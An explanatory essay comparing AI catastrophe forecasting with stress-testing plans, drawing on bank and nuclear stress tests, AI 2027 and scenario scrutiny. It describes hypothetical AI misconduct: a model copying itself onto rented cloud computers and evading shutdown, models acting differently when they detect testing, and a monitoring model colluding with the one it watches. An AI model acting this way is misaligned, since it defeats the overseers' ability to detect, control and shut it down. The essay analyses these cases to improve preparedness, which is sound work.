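# Extreme AI scenarios as stress tests rather than predictions

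## What is the difference between forecasting a disaster and testing a plan against it?

A forecast of a disaster is a claim about how likely it is or when it will happen. A stress test checks whether a plan or system would hold if the disaster happened. Anyone who looks after a dam needs to estimate the chance that it fails before 2030, and also to know whether the sirens would wake the people at the campsite downstream if it failed at night. Bank supervisors and flood planners have used stress tests for years. AI companies and governments have begun to use them for possible AI disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

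Forecasters and testers both start from a scenario, which is a description of a course of events. A scenario makes no claim about how likely those events are unless the writer adds one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its story of superhuman AI as a best guess at the future, so it is a forecast as well as a scenario. An emergency planner who writes a story about a poisoned reservoir, however, may have no opinion on whether anyone will poison it this year. She wants to know whether the water company can shut the valves in time.

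### How each can be wrong

A forecast gives the probability that a scenario will happen by a certain date. A stress test shows whether a plan would hold if the scenario happened and, if not, at which step it would fail.

A single outcome rarely shows that a forecast was wrong. If someone gave an event a 10% chance and it happened, the forecast may still have been right, since about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. Analysts therefore score forecasters over many questions, most often with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, they take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

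Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% probability and exactly one of them happens. The nine that did not happen add 0.1² = 0.01 each to her total and the one that did adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 0.90 and an average of 0.09. A rival who answered 0% every time would score 0.10, which is slightly worse. More generally, if events of some kind happen with frequency q and the forecaster always answers p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so she does best by giving the probability she really believes.

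The same formula barely penalizes a forecaster for ruling out a rare, extreme event. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who answers "never" scores worse by an average of only (0.001)², or one millionth, than one who gives the exact chance. No realistic number of questions would distinguish the two by their Brier scores, but a planner who believed the first would not prepare for the event at all.

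Forecasts about AI have a mixed record even on ordinary questions. The research group Convergence Analysis cites a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.207 for yes-or-no AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, which gives those forecasts Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84 on that question. Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions now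 have answers, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with what people believed about long-run risks. So far, then, a good short-run record is little help in deciding whose estimate of an AI catastrophe to trust.

A stress test, by contrast, is wrong if the tester misjudges how the plan would perform in S, and one can often check that without waiting for S to happen. If she reports that the sirens will not wake people at the campsite, an engineer can sound them one night while a colleague sleeps there in a tent. Her report would be no less correct if the dam stood for another two centuries.

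Her report can also be true but of little use. If S is impossible, nobody needs to know how the plan would perform in it. And a plan that works in one scenario may fail in a similar one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

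A forecast can depend on a scenario without being a stress test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Neither forecast is about a particular plan, so nobody could learn from them which safeguard would fail.

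### A model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues sketch a case that shows both methods applied to the same events. An AI company's unreleased model copies itself out of the company's network and starts running on computers rented from a cloud provider.

The forecaster asks how likely it is that someone will find such a model this year. She first has to decide what counts, such as whether to include a partial copy or a case where a human thief moved the files. Next she would normally look for a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but Convergence Analysis points out that many questions about extreme AI risk have no clear set of similar events. So she may break the question into parts. Suppose she estimates a 50% chance that some unreleased model is able to do this, a 20% chance that such a model gets an opening, a 40% chance that it then makes the attempt and succeeds,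 and a 50% chance that somebody finds it. Multiplied together, these invented numbers give 2%. The last factor matters more than it may seem, because an escape that nobody notices will go into the record as "did not happen".

The tester supposes that the model has already left the company's network and asks who would notice. The company's security staff might see a very large outgoing transfer of data. The cloud provider might see nothing odd, only a customer who pays on time and uses a lot of chips. If somebody does notice and reports it, the tester asks which agency is responsible: the police, the national cybersecurity centre, or a government AI institute that tests models but has no power to give orders. The tester also asks whom that agency must consult, and what legal power would let it see the provider's records and have the machines switched off.

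Someone testing the plan might find that the provider will cut off a paying customer only on a court order, and that no official knows who would apply for one. The plan would then fail between establishing who owns the system and shutting it down. Others could check this finding by reading the statute and calling the provider's legal department. It would hold whether the forecaster put the probability of the disaster at 2% or 0.02%.

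She could find the same gap with a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works back to the events that could cause it. If the failure is that the model is still running a week after its discovery, she might trace it to a provider in a country with no agreement on such orders, or to copies on the machines of three different firms. She could also run a tabletop exercise, in which officials or staff rehearse their response to a scenario by talking it through. This is an inexpensive way to discover, for example, that two agencies each believe the other is in charge.

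Mengesha and colleagues tried something similar on paper for governments as a whole. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a library of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they rated 12 of the 13 as both necessary and without a substitute, meaning that a gap in any one would make the response fail. The researchers did the rating themselves, at most twice per item, and they treat the numbers as tentative. The result is still useful because it gives governments a list of things to build, which even an accurate probability of escape would not provide.

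### Why planners need both

Testing a plan still requires some judgement of probability, because a tester could write endless scenarios and has to choose among them. Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used, 12 concerned terrorism, and according to Mengesha and colleagues this skewed the resulting list of needs toward terrorist threats. They choose scenarios for variety instead. Within each class of threat, they take three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This helps keep a planner's particular worry from dominating the selection, but they still had to decide which four classes of threat to build scenario libraries for. British risk assessors use the reasonable worst case, the most severe version of a risk that planners still judge plausible, which also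 requires a rough judgement of likelihood.

Likelihood matters more when a government decides how much to spend. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the escaped model would do £5 billion of damage and that a new shutdown power would halve it. At a 2% chance a year, the power is worth up to 0.02 × £2.5 billion, or £50 million a year. At 0.02%, it is worth up to £500,000. The budget therefore depends on both the tester's estimate of how much damage the power would prevent and the forecaster's estimate of how likely the escape is. Mengesha and colleagues expect any broad set of scenarios to produce a longer list of needs than a government can afford. Their method gives every scenario equal weight, but a government that trusts its forecasts can use different weights.

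Forecasters also benefit from stress tests. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a decision-maker little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. Stress tests are a good source of such questions. If a plan works in some scenarios and fails in others, Convergence Analysis argues that forecasters should estimate which group of scenarios is more likely.

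### Acting without an agreed forecast

Many governments plan by what RAND researchers call "predict-then-act." They estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk, rank the risks, and prepare for those at the top. This method is hard to improve on for risks with many past cases, such as house fires. But a planner who has no good estimate for a risk cannot rank it, so she may never test a plan against it. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that its assessors judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues think these limits exclude the kind of novel risk that advanced AI poses.

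Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes in its definition. Forecasts of advanced AI currently fit this description very well.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all the tasks of every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming they did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039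 and a 25% chance of one after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The forecasts from November, by contrast, give dates and probabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than do without it. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reported that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, again if nobody slows down. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind put the chance of a runaway acceleration of AI research in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author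 of the November update, put it above 50%.

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of it comes from timing, since the spring panel answered before METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. The panel's forecasts had also begun to look too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the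 last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

That record is a reason to discount the later dates, but it does not settle the argument, which is partly about the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first endorsed METR's findings but has since grown less comfortable doing so. He thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the speed-up, which METR attributed mostly to AI. He also objects to other forecasters' inference from the findings that faster AI research will quickly lead to AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything. METR measured only how far AI speeds up AI research. People with longer timelines expect a bottleneck between faster research and such AI, such as the need to collect data in other fields. Nobody has yet observed that transition, so there is no track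 record to consult.

The alternative to predict-then-act is called "monitor-and-adapt". Planners test plans against many different futures, look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, and decide in advance which signs would make them change course. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a computer version in which analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how a plan fares across plausible futures, without trying to find the best-estimate future. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs for AI, such as a system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI doing more than half of AI research. They would still have planners use forecasts, and they think trends in computing power and investment are informative, but they note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing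 on its probability. Erdil and Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion from opposite sides of a dispute. Patel reports that both think the world needs a sensible plan whether the probability is 20% or 50%.

### Where AI developers use stress tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might argue that its model can safely work on the internal network because limits on outgoing data would stop the model if it tried to copy itself out. That argument is only as strong as the testing of those limits.

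A frontier safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is an AI company's published set of rules requiring safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. These levels, called capability thresholds, let the company commit to act without predicting when a model will reach them.

Red-teaming means testing a system or plan by having people or models attack it. In the rented-computer case, a red team might play the escaped model and try to open a cloud account under a false name. The company would learn more if the team succeeded than if it failed, because a cleverer adversary might still get through where the team did not.

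## How do banks and nuclear regulators use scenarios they do not expect?

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American bank supervisors wanted to know whether the country's 19 largest banking groups could survive a recession deeper than the one economists were predicting. All 19 had ended 2008 with more capital than the rules required. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which a bank does not have to repay, so it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Without knowing how bad the recession would get, the supervisors could still work out how much capital each bank would have left after a severe one.

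### The American test of 2009

Supervisors first wrote two scenarios for the economy in 2009 and 2010. The baseline followed the consensus forecast, and the "more adverse" scenario described a deeper and longer slump. Each bank estimated what it would lose in the slump on its mortgages, credit cards and trading positions, and what it would earn over the same period. Supervisors checked these estimates against their own benchmarks and settled on final figures. They then compared the capital each bank would have at the end of 2010 with two minimums, both set as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The minimums were 6% for a broad measure of capital and 4% for common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that takes losses first. A bank that would fall short had a month to write a plan for raising the difference and until early November to carry it out.

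Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $7 billion of common equity, a ratio of 7%. In the slump it would lose $9 billion and earn $5 billion, leaving $3 billion of equity, or 3% if its assets stayed the same. It therefore has to raise $1 billion now to bring that to 4%, even if its managers think, perhaps rightly, that the slump is unlikely.

In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the Federal Reserve estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the more adverse scenario. They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in any two years since 1921, including the Depression. Ten of the banks would need more capital, a total of $185 billion based on their finances at the end of 2008. Asset sales, other capital measures and good earnings in early 2009 had cut that to $75 billion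 by the time the results came out in May.

The Federal Reserve warned that "the estimates are not forecasts or expected outcomes", and it was virtually certain that the economy would not follow either scenario exactly. The banks still had to act on the estimates. By November, the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Dallas Fed (2009).

### A test that was too mild

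European supervisors ran a similar test on 90 banks in 2011. The European Central Bank wrote the two-year adverse scenario, and the pass mark was 5% on Core Tier 1, a measure of high-quality capital. The European Banking Authority, or EBA (2011), recommended giving any bank below the mark three months to present a plan for reaching it.

Dexia, a Belgian-French lender, passed the stress test easily. Its capital ratio was projected to fall from 12.1% to 10.4% in the adverse scenario, and only eight of the 90 banks tested would end up with a higher ratio, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. On 15 July Dexia said in a news release that it had no need to raise capital. It took a government bailout 86 days later, according to a newspaper column reposted on Value Investing World (2011). Belgium paid €4 billion for the Belgian arm of the bank and also gave guarantees.

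The scenario did not include a default by any government in the euro area, although Greece had needed a rescue the year before and Dexia held a lot of government debt. The test also concentrated on solvency, meaning whether a bank's assets are worth more than its debts. A bank that relies heavily on short-term borrowing, as Dexia did, can fail within weeks if lenders stop renewing their loans, whatever its capital ratio.

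Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported that a European Commission spokesperson defended the test by saying that markets for government debt had worsened since July. This is a weak defence, because the supervisors wrote an adverse scenario to find out what would happen if conditions got worse, and they left out the kind of worsening already under way.

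Supervisors may have had a reason to leave out a default by a euro-area government. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* described the test's assumptions as intended to restore confidence in the banks, and supervisors with that aim would be reluctant to publish a scenario that might frighten investors. The column on Dexia goes further and calls the rules rigged, pointing out that Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks passed the 2010 test and collapsed soon afterwards. But reluctance alone would be enough to produce a mild test.

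American supervisors also wanted to restore confidence in 2009, but they were in a better position to report bad news because the US Treasury had offered banks capital until they could raise it privately. Supervisors could announce that ten banks needed more money without leaving investors to wonder where it would come from.

### Starting from the failure

A tester who is unsure how severe to make a scenario can instead start from a failure and work back to its causes, as in the reverse stress tests described earlier. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority requires banks to do this. Under its *Reverse Stress Testing* rule, a bank must test its business plan "to failure" by identifying a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assessing how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the bank is willing to accept, it must take measures to prevent or reduce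 that risk.

A bank might make 25-year mortgage loans with money it borrows for a month at a time. In an ordinary stress test, its managers might suppose that house prices fall by 30% and find that the bank survives. In a reverse stress test, they ask what could close the bank by Christmas. The answer might be that nobody renews the bank's own borrowing for five weeks, which a rumour could cause even while house prices are rising. Someone at Dexia who asked that question in the spring of 2011 would have had a good chance of finding the bank's real weakness.

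Managers still have to estimate how likely the scenario is, but only after they have described how the bank fails, so they cannot skip the exercise by calling failure improbable. According to the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* guidance, the exercise is meant to make a bank more aware of the vulnerabilities in its business model. Its weakness is that the bank itself picks the circumstances, estimates their likelihood and decides how much risk is acceptable. Managers who would rather not know about the vulnerabilities can choose a scenario, such as a meteorite strike, that reveals little about them.

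### Beyond the design basis

Nuclear regulators have long required plants to withstand events that nobody expects in a given year. Designers have to show that a plant could go through each of a list of design-basis accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, without a serious release of radiation. They also set a design level for natural hazards, such as the highest flood the plant must withstand. Accidents beyond the design basis are more severe than these or involve more equipment failing at once.

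In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima nuclear plant, and a tsunami higher than the designers had allowed for then flooded most of the backup generators. European leaders asked for a review of every nuclear plant in the EU. *Nuclear safety stress tests*, by ENSREG, the group of European regulators that developed the method, describes the tests as reassessments of the plants' safety margins. Operators had to examine how each plant was protected under the conditions it was designed for and how much more it could withstand.

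The nuclear stress tests examined extreme natural events, the management of severe accidents, and a prolonged loss of electric power or cooling. According to EU Monitor, operators had to consider the loss of power or cooling whatever had caused it. They therefore did not have to argue about whether a flood, storm or fire was likely enough to count. They assumed the power was gone and asked what would happen next. FANC's *Belgian stress tests* (2011), a specification from Belgium's nuclear regulator, says they also had to assume that the measures for managing the accident would fail one after another.

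The operators were looking above all for what nuclear engineers call a cliff edge, the point where slightly worse conditions cause a sudden failure. FANC gives two examples: water coming over the top of a protective dike, and batteries running out after all other power has gone. Suppose a plant's designers allowed for a flood of 5 metres and its owners built the dike to 6. A flood of 5.9 metres does no damage, while one of 6.1 metres reaches the generators. The two floods are almost equally likely, and nobody could forecast which will come, but the owners now know that the plant has a one-metre margin and what fails first beyond it. They can raise the dike or move the generators upstairs, which would also help if the dike broke.

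If a bank supervisor reports only a pass or a fail, nobody learns how the bank would fare in a slightly deeper recession. A bank that would end the recession with a capital ratio of 4.1% passes a 4% test, whether a deeper recession would lower that ratio by another tenth of a point or make the bank collapse. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* reports that nuclear operators also had to work out how long they would have in a severe accident before damage to the fuel became unavoidable. An emergency team can check its plan against that figure. For example, a plan fails if the batteries last eight hours and the replacement generator is ten hours away by road.

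The operators assessed their own plants by the end of October 2011. National regulators reviewed these assessments, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports in 2012. Critics thought the exercise depended too much on trusting the operators. A study published by Greens/EFA (2011), the green group in the European Parliament, criticised the specifications for giving no criteria for deciding whether a plant was robust enough. The specifications also left out terrorism, ageing materials and management quality, and operators could rely on licence documents that were often out of date.

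The objection about ageing seems to me the most damaging, because a margin calculated for a new pipe may not exist in a corroded one.

The lack of pass criteria matters less for finding weaknesses, because a plant's owner can act on a safety margin of one metre without being told whether it is enough. But without those criteria no plant could fail, so any repairs depended on what each national regulator did with the findings.

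### What makes a test bind

A bank or plant operator is likely to act on a bad result if three conditions hold. First, someone else sets the scenario, so the tested party cannot choose one it will survive. Second, the examiners fix the pass mark before they see the results, so they cannot lower it for a favourite. Third, failure has consequences for the tested party. Dexia's test met all three conditions and still missed the danger, because they make a bank take the result seriously but don't ensure that the scenario is severe enough.

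The American bank stress test, held annually since 2011, has met these conditions for most of its history. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) credits stress testing with making large banks more resilient and values the early warnings it lets supervisors give. Banks have also had to meet other, stricter rules since the financial crisis, so it is hard to isolate the tests' contribution.

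The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a global recession in which US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, share prices fall by about 58% and house prices fall by 30%. It repeats that the scenarios "are not Federal Reserve forecasts". Supervisors generally make the scenario harsher when the economy is doing well, which is when a forecaster would be least worried.

A large bank must hold common equity of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a "stress capital buffer" based on its stress test result. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the buffer as the largest fall in this equity ratio during the imagined recession, plus a year of dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If the ratio falls by 3 percentage points and dividends equal another 0.5, the buffer is 3.5% and the bank must hold 8%. The eight banks that matter most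 to the global financial system must hold more. A bank that drops below its requirement faces limits on payouts to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

In June the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that all 32 banks tested would stay above the minimum despite $708 billion of projected losses. Their combined ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in the 2024 test. The Levy Economics Institute attributes the improvement to higher projected revenue, much of it from high interest rates, rather than smaller losses. It also objects that interest rates always fall in the scenario, so the test omits a recession in which rates stay high and cut the value of the banks' bonds. This omission is a milder version of the mistake in Dexia's test.

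The 2026 results also had no effect on how much capital the banks must hold. The Federal Reserve had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when its models will take account of public comments. Governor Michael Barr, who wanted buffers based on the banks' current risks, dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026).

On 30 September the board made broader changes permanent by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Federal Reserve will invite comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028. A two-year average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. This roughly halves the swings in the capital a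 bank must hold if results vary randomly, but it makes the requirement lag behind risks that are growing steadily.

In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) argued that once banks can see the Federal Reserve's stress-test models, they will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate and tidy up their balance sheets for the test. He also expected banks to complain about the parts that are too harsh and keep quiet about those that are too lenient. He warned that they may neglect their own risk management and all come to rely on the Federal Reserve's view of risk. He calculated that the new models for loans, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. Under the proposal, a new revenue model was expected to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that it would.

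Supporters of the changes also have a reasonable case. It is hard for a bank to plan its capital around a secret model, and outsiders cannot check one for mistakes. Barr notes that the proposal itself acknowledged that gaming would increase. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the increase, which nobody has quantified.

Some critics would drop the third condition instead. Barr called in September 2025 for separating the stress tests from capital requirements, Banking Dive reported. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, wants supervisors to use the test as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banks have less reason to fight or game a test that doesn't affect their capital requirements, so supervisors could make it harsher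 and change it more often. Supervisors would then need another way to make a weak bank raise money. A regulator could reasonably run both a predictable test that has consequences and one with stranger scenarios to find unexpected weaknesses.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

In 2009, bank supervisors could compare the 9.1% loss rate in their scenario with almost 90 years of bank records and see that it was severe. Nobody has a similar record of losses from escaped AI models or from biological weapons made with a model's help, so an AI tester cannot show that her scenario is at least as bad as the worst past case.

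AI companies also have no agreed measure comparable to capital. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss whether the loss came from mortgages, fraud or copper trading, so supervisors can reduce a bank's condition to one ratio and set a pass mark for it. AI safeguards are much more specific. A limit on outgoing data may stop a model from copying itself out of the company's network, but it does nothing about a customer who asks the model for help with a virus. A company could guard well against one of these risks and poorly against the other, and combining the two into a single score would make no sense.

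The nuclear tests are a better guide here because their results came in several units, such as metres of dike and hours of battery. For the model on rented computers, a tester could assume that the limit on outgoing data has failed, then that the company's monitoring has failed too, and measure how many hours pass before somebody can switch the machines off. She could also look for cliff edges, which might include the moment when the model has copies at a second provider and a court order against the first no longer ends the incident.

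Banks and AI companies can both adapt to the tests they face, but in AI the threat can adapt too. Banks may rearrange their assets to suit a test, as Barr fears, but nobody directs a recession at the weakest bank. A thief who wants to steal a model will look for a safeguard that the company did not test. The model itself may behave well during a test if it can tell that it is being tested, then behave differently in use. A safeguard that stopped last year's model may also fail to stop this year's. Testers therefore need to repeat AI tests whenever the model changes and keep some of the details secret. That secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests were any good.

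AI companies also write their own frontier safety frameworks. Where no regulator intervenes, a company chooses the scenario, the pass mark and what happens if it fails. A British bank does much the same in a reverse stress test, but it must also pass tests that its supervisor sets.

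## Which extreme AI scenarios exist, and can plans be tested against them?

The best-known extreme AI scenario began as an attempt to predict the future, unlike the recessions in bank stress tests, which supervisors don't expect to happen.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China's leaders pool the country's AI research under a company named DeepCent, and their intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, although nobody knows whether it would try. Later, Agent-4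 makes research 50 times faster. OpenBrain is unsure whether Agent-4 is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The slowdown is meant to be the more hopeful of the two, but *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

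AI 2027 describes its story as a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It also calls the prediction task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go.

A best guess can still be unlikely. If a story has 20 details and each has a 95% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has a 36% chance of being right. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working a story out in detail is valuable even if that story is improbable. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author suggested that readers think of *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", or one with roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

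### How the dates moved

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved both dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

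In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own story. They found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The story starts in April 2025, so at that pace an event it places 21 months later, in January 2027, would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and happen in December 2027. The leap to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. By November Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's findings at Anthropic that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the story. Three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their own model.

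Kokotajlo's date therefore moved more than two years later and then returned, all within 19 months. A government that rewrote its plans after each update would have shelved them in January and resumed them in November.

### What the critics leave standing

The most common complaint is that the story moves too fast. *My AI predictions for 2027* calls the authors "way off", and the reply was that they all expected a later date too. The timing matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do first, but much less to someone who wants to know what OpenBrain's managers would do about Agent-4, because they would face the same choice in 2033.

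Tadepalli doubts that faster AI research would soon lead to superintelligence, and he thinks AI speeds up research less than reported. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI let them work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, which he finds hard to believe. He infers a gain of only about 1.3 times from a survey of OpenAI's researchers. He also cites Google DeepMind's return to the lead group as evidence against the idea that the company with the best internal models pulls away from the rest.

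If Tadepalli is right, the last third of the story is doubtful. A planner can still use the earlier part, because a model only needs to be good at hacking to copy itself out of a company, and spies can steal a model that is far from superhuman. His point about DeepMind also suggests a harder test. A plan in which the president calls the head of the one leading company should also work if there are three leading companies and the head of one can't be reached.

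Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, doubts the part of *AI 2027* about deception. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he calls the scenario much more realistic than the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it relies on a chain of steadily better models inside believable institutions. But he thinks it is becoming less likely. He argues that today's models cut corners on their assigned task but do not secretly work on a different one. If so, a company could use one model to monitor another without much fear that they would collude.

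Barak's argument is about today's models, and he accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable ones. A tester can therefore treat his reassurance as a safeguard and assume it fails, as the nuclear operators did with their power supplies. In this scenario, the monitoring model is covering for the other one. If nothing else in the company would catch them, that is useful to know whether or not Barak is right about the odds.

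In AI 2027, China's government merges the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026. The AI Futures Project lists this among the scenario's errors because, as far as it could tell, the merger had not happened by August 2026. The mistake doesn't undermine a test of a plan to stop spies from stealing a model, but it may undermine a test of a treaty plan, which depends on who in China controls the computers and can promise to turn them off. Mistakes about who the actors are and what they want weaken a test more than mistakes about dates.

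### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the policy probably has a flaw.

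Their fullest example is a law making AI companies strictly liable for harm, so that a company pays for damage its models cause even if it was careful. They test the law by imagining it in force midway through *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain is using Agent-4 inside the company without knowing whether it is aligned. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting Agent-4 down would cripple its own research and give DeepCent the lead.

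The law seems unlikely to change that decision. If OpenBrain continues and nothing goes wrong, there is no damage to pay for, and if it loses control, there may be no court left to award damages. Fear of lawsuits might have stopped some risky public releases a year earlier, but Agent-4 has not gone on sale.

A supporter of the law could answer that this is the wrong story, and that perhaps the main danger is a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital, in which case the courts still function and the company pays. The AI Futures Project accepts this answer, and thinks the exercise is successful if it gets people arguing about which future is more plausible. The supporter could also say that the law was only meant to solve part of the problem. The project then advises finding a story in which that part matters, and asking how likely the story is and how much the writer had to contrive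 events to reach it. This seems fair to the law, but someone who fears a race to build misaligned AI can't defend liability as the main remedy.

The authors used the same method to find a gap in their own work. While drafting a story in which America and China agree to pause AI development, they noticed that neither side could check that the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and made developing the technology a higher priority of their own.

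That story became the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction". One reader commented that it never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, although the government has legal powers it could use and voters might approve. The question about equilibrium should expose this sort of gap, since a deal with China would look quite different if one side's government owned the AI companies.

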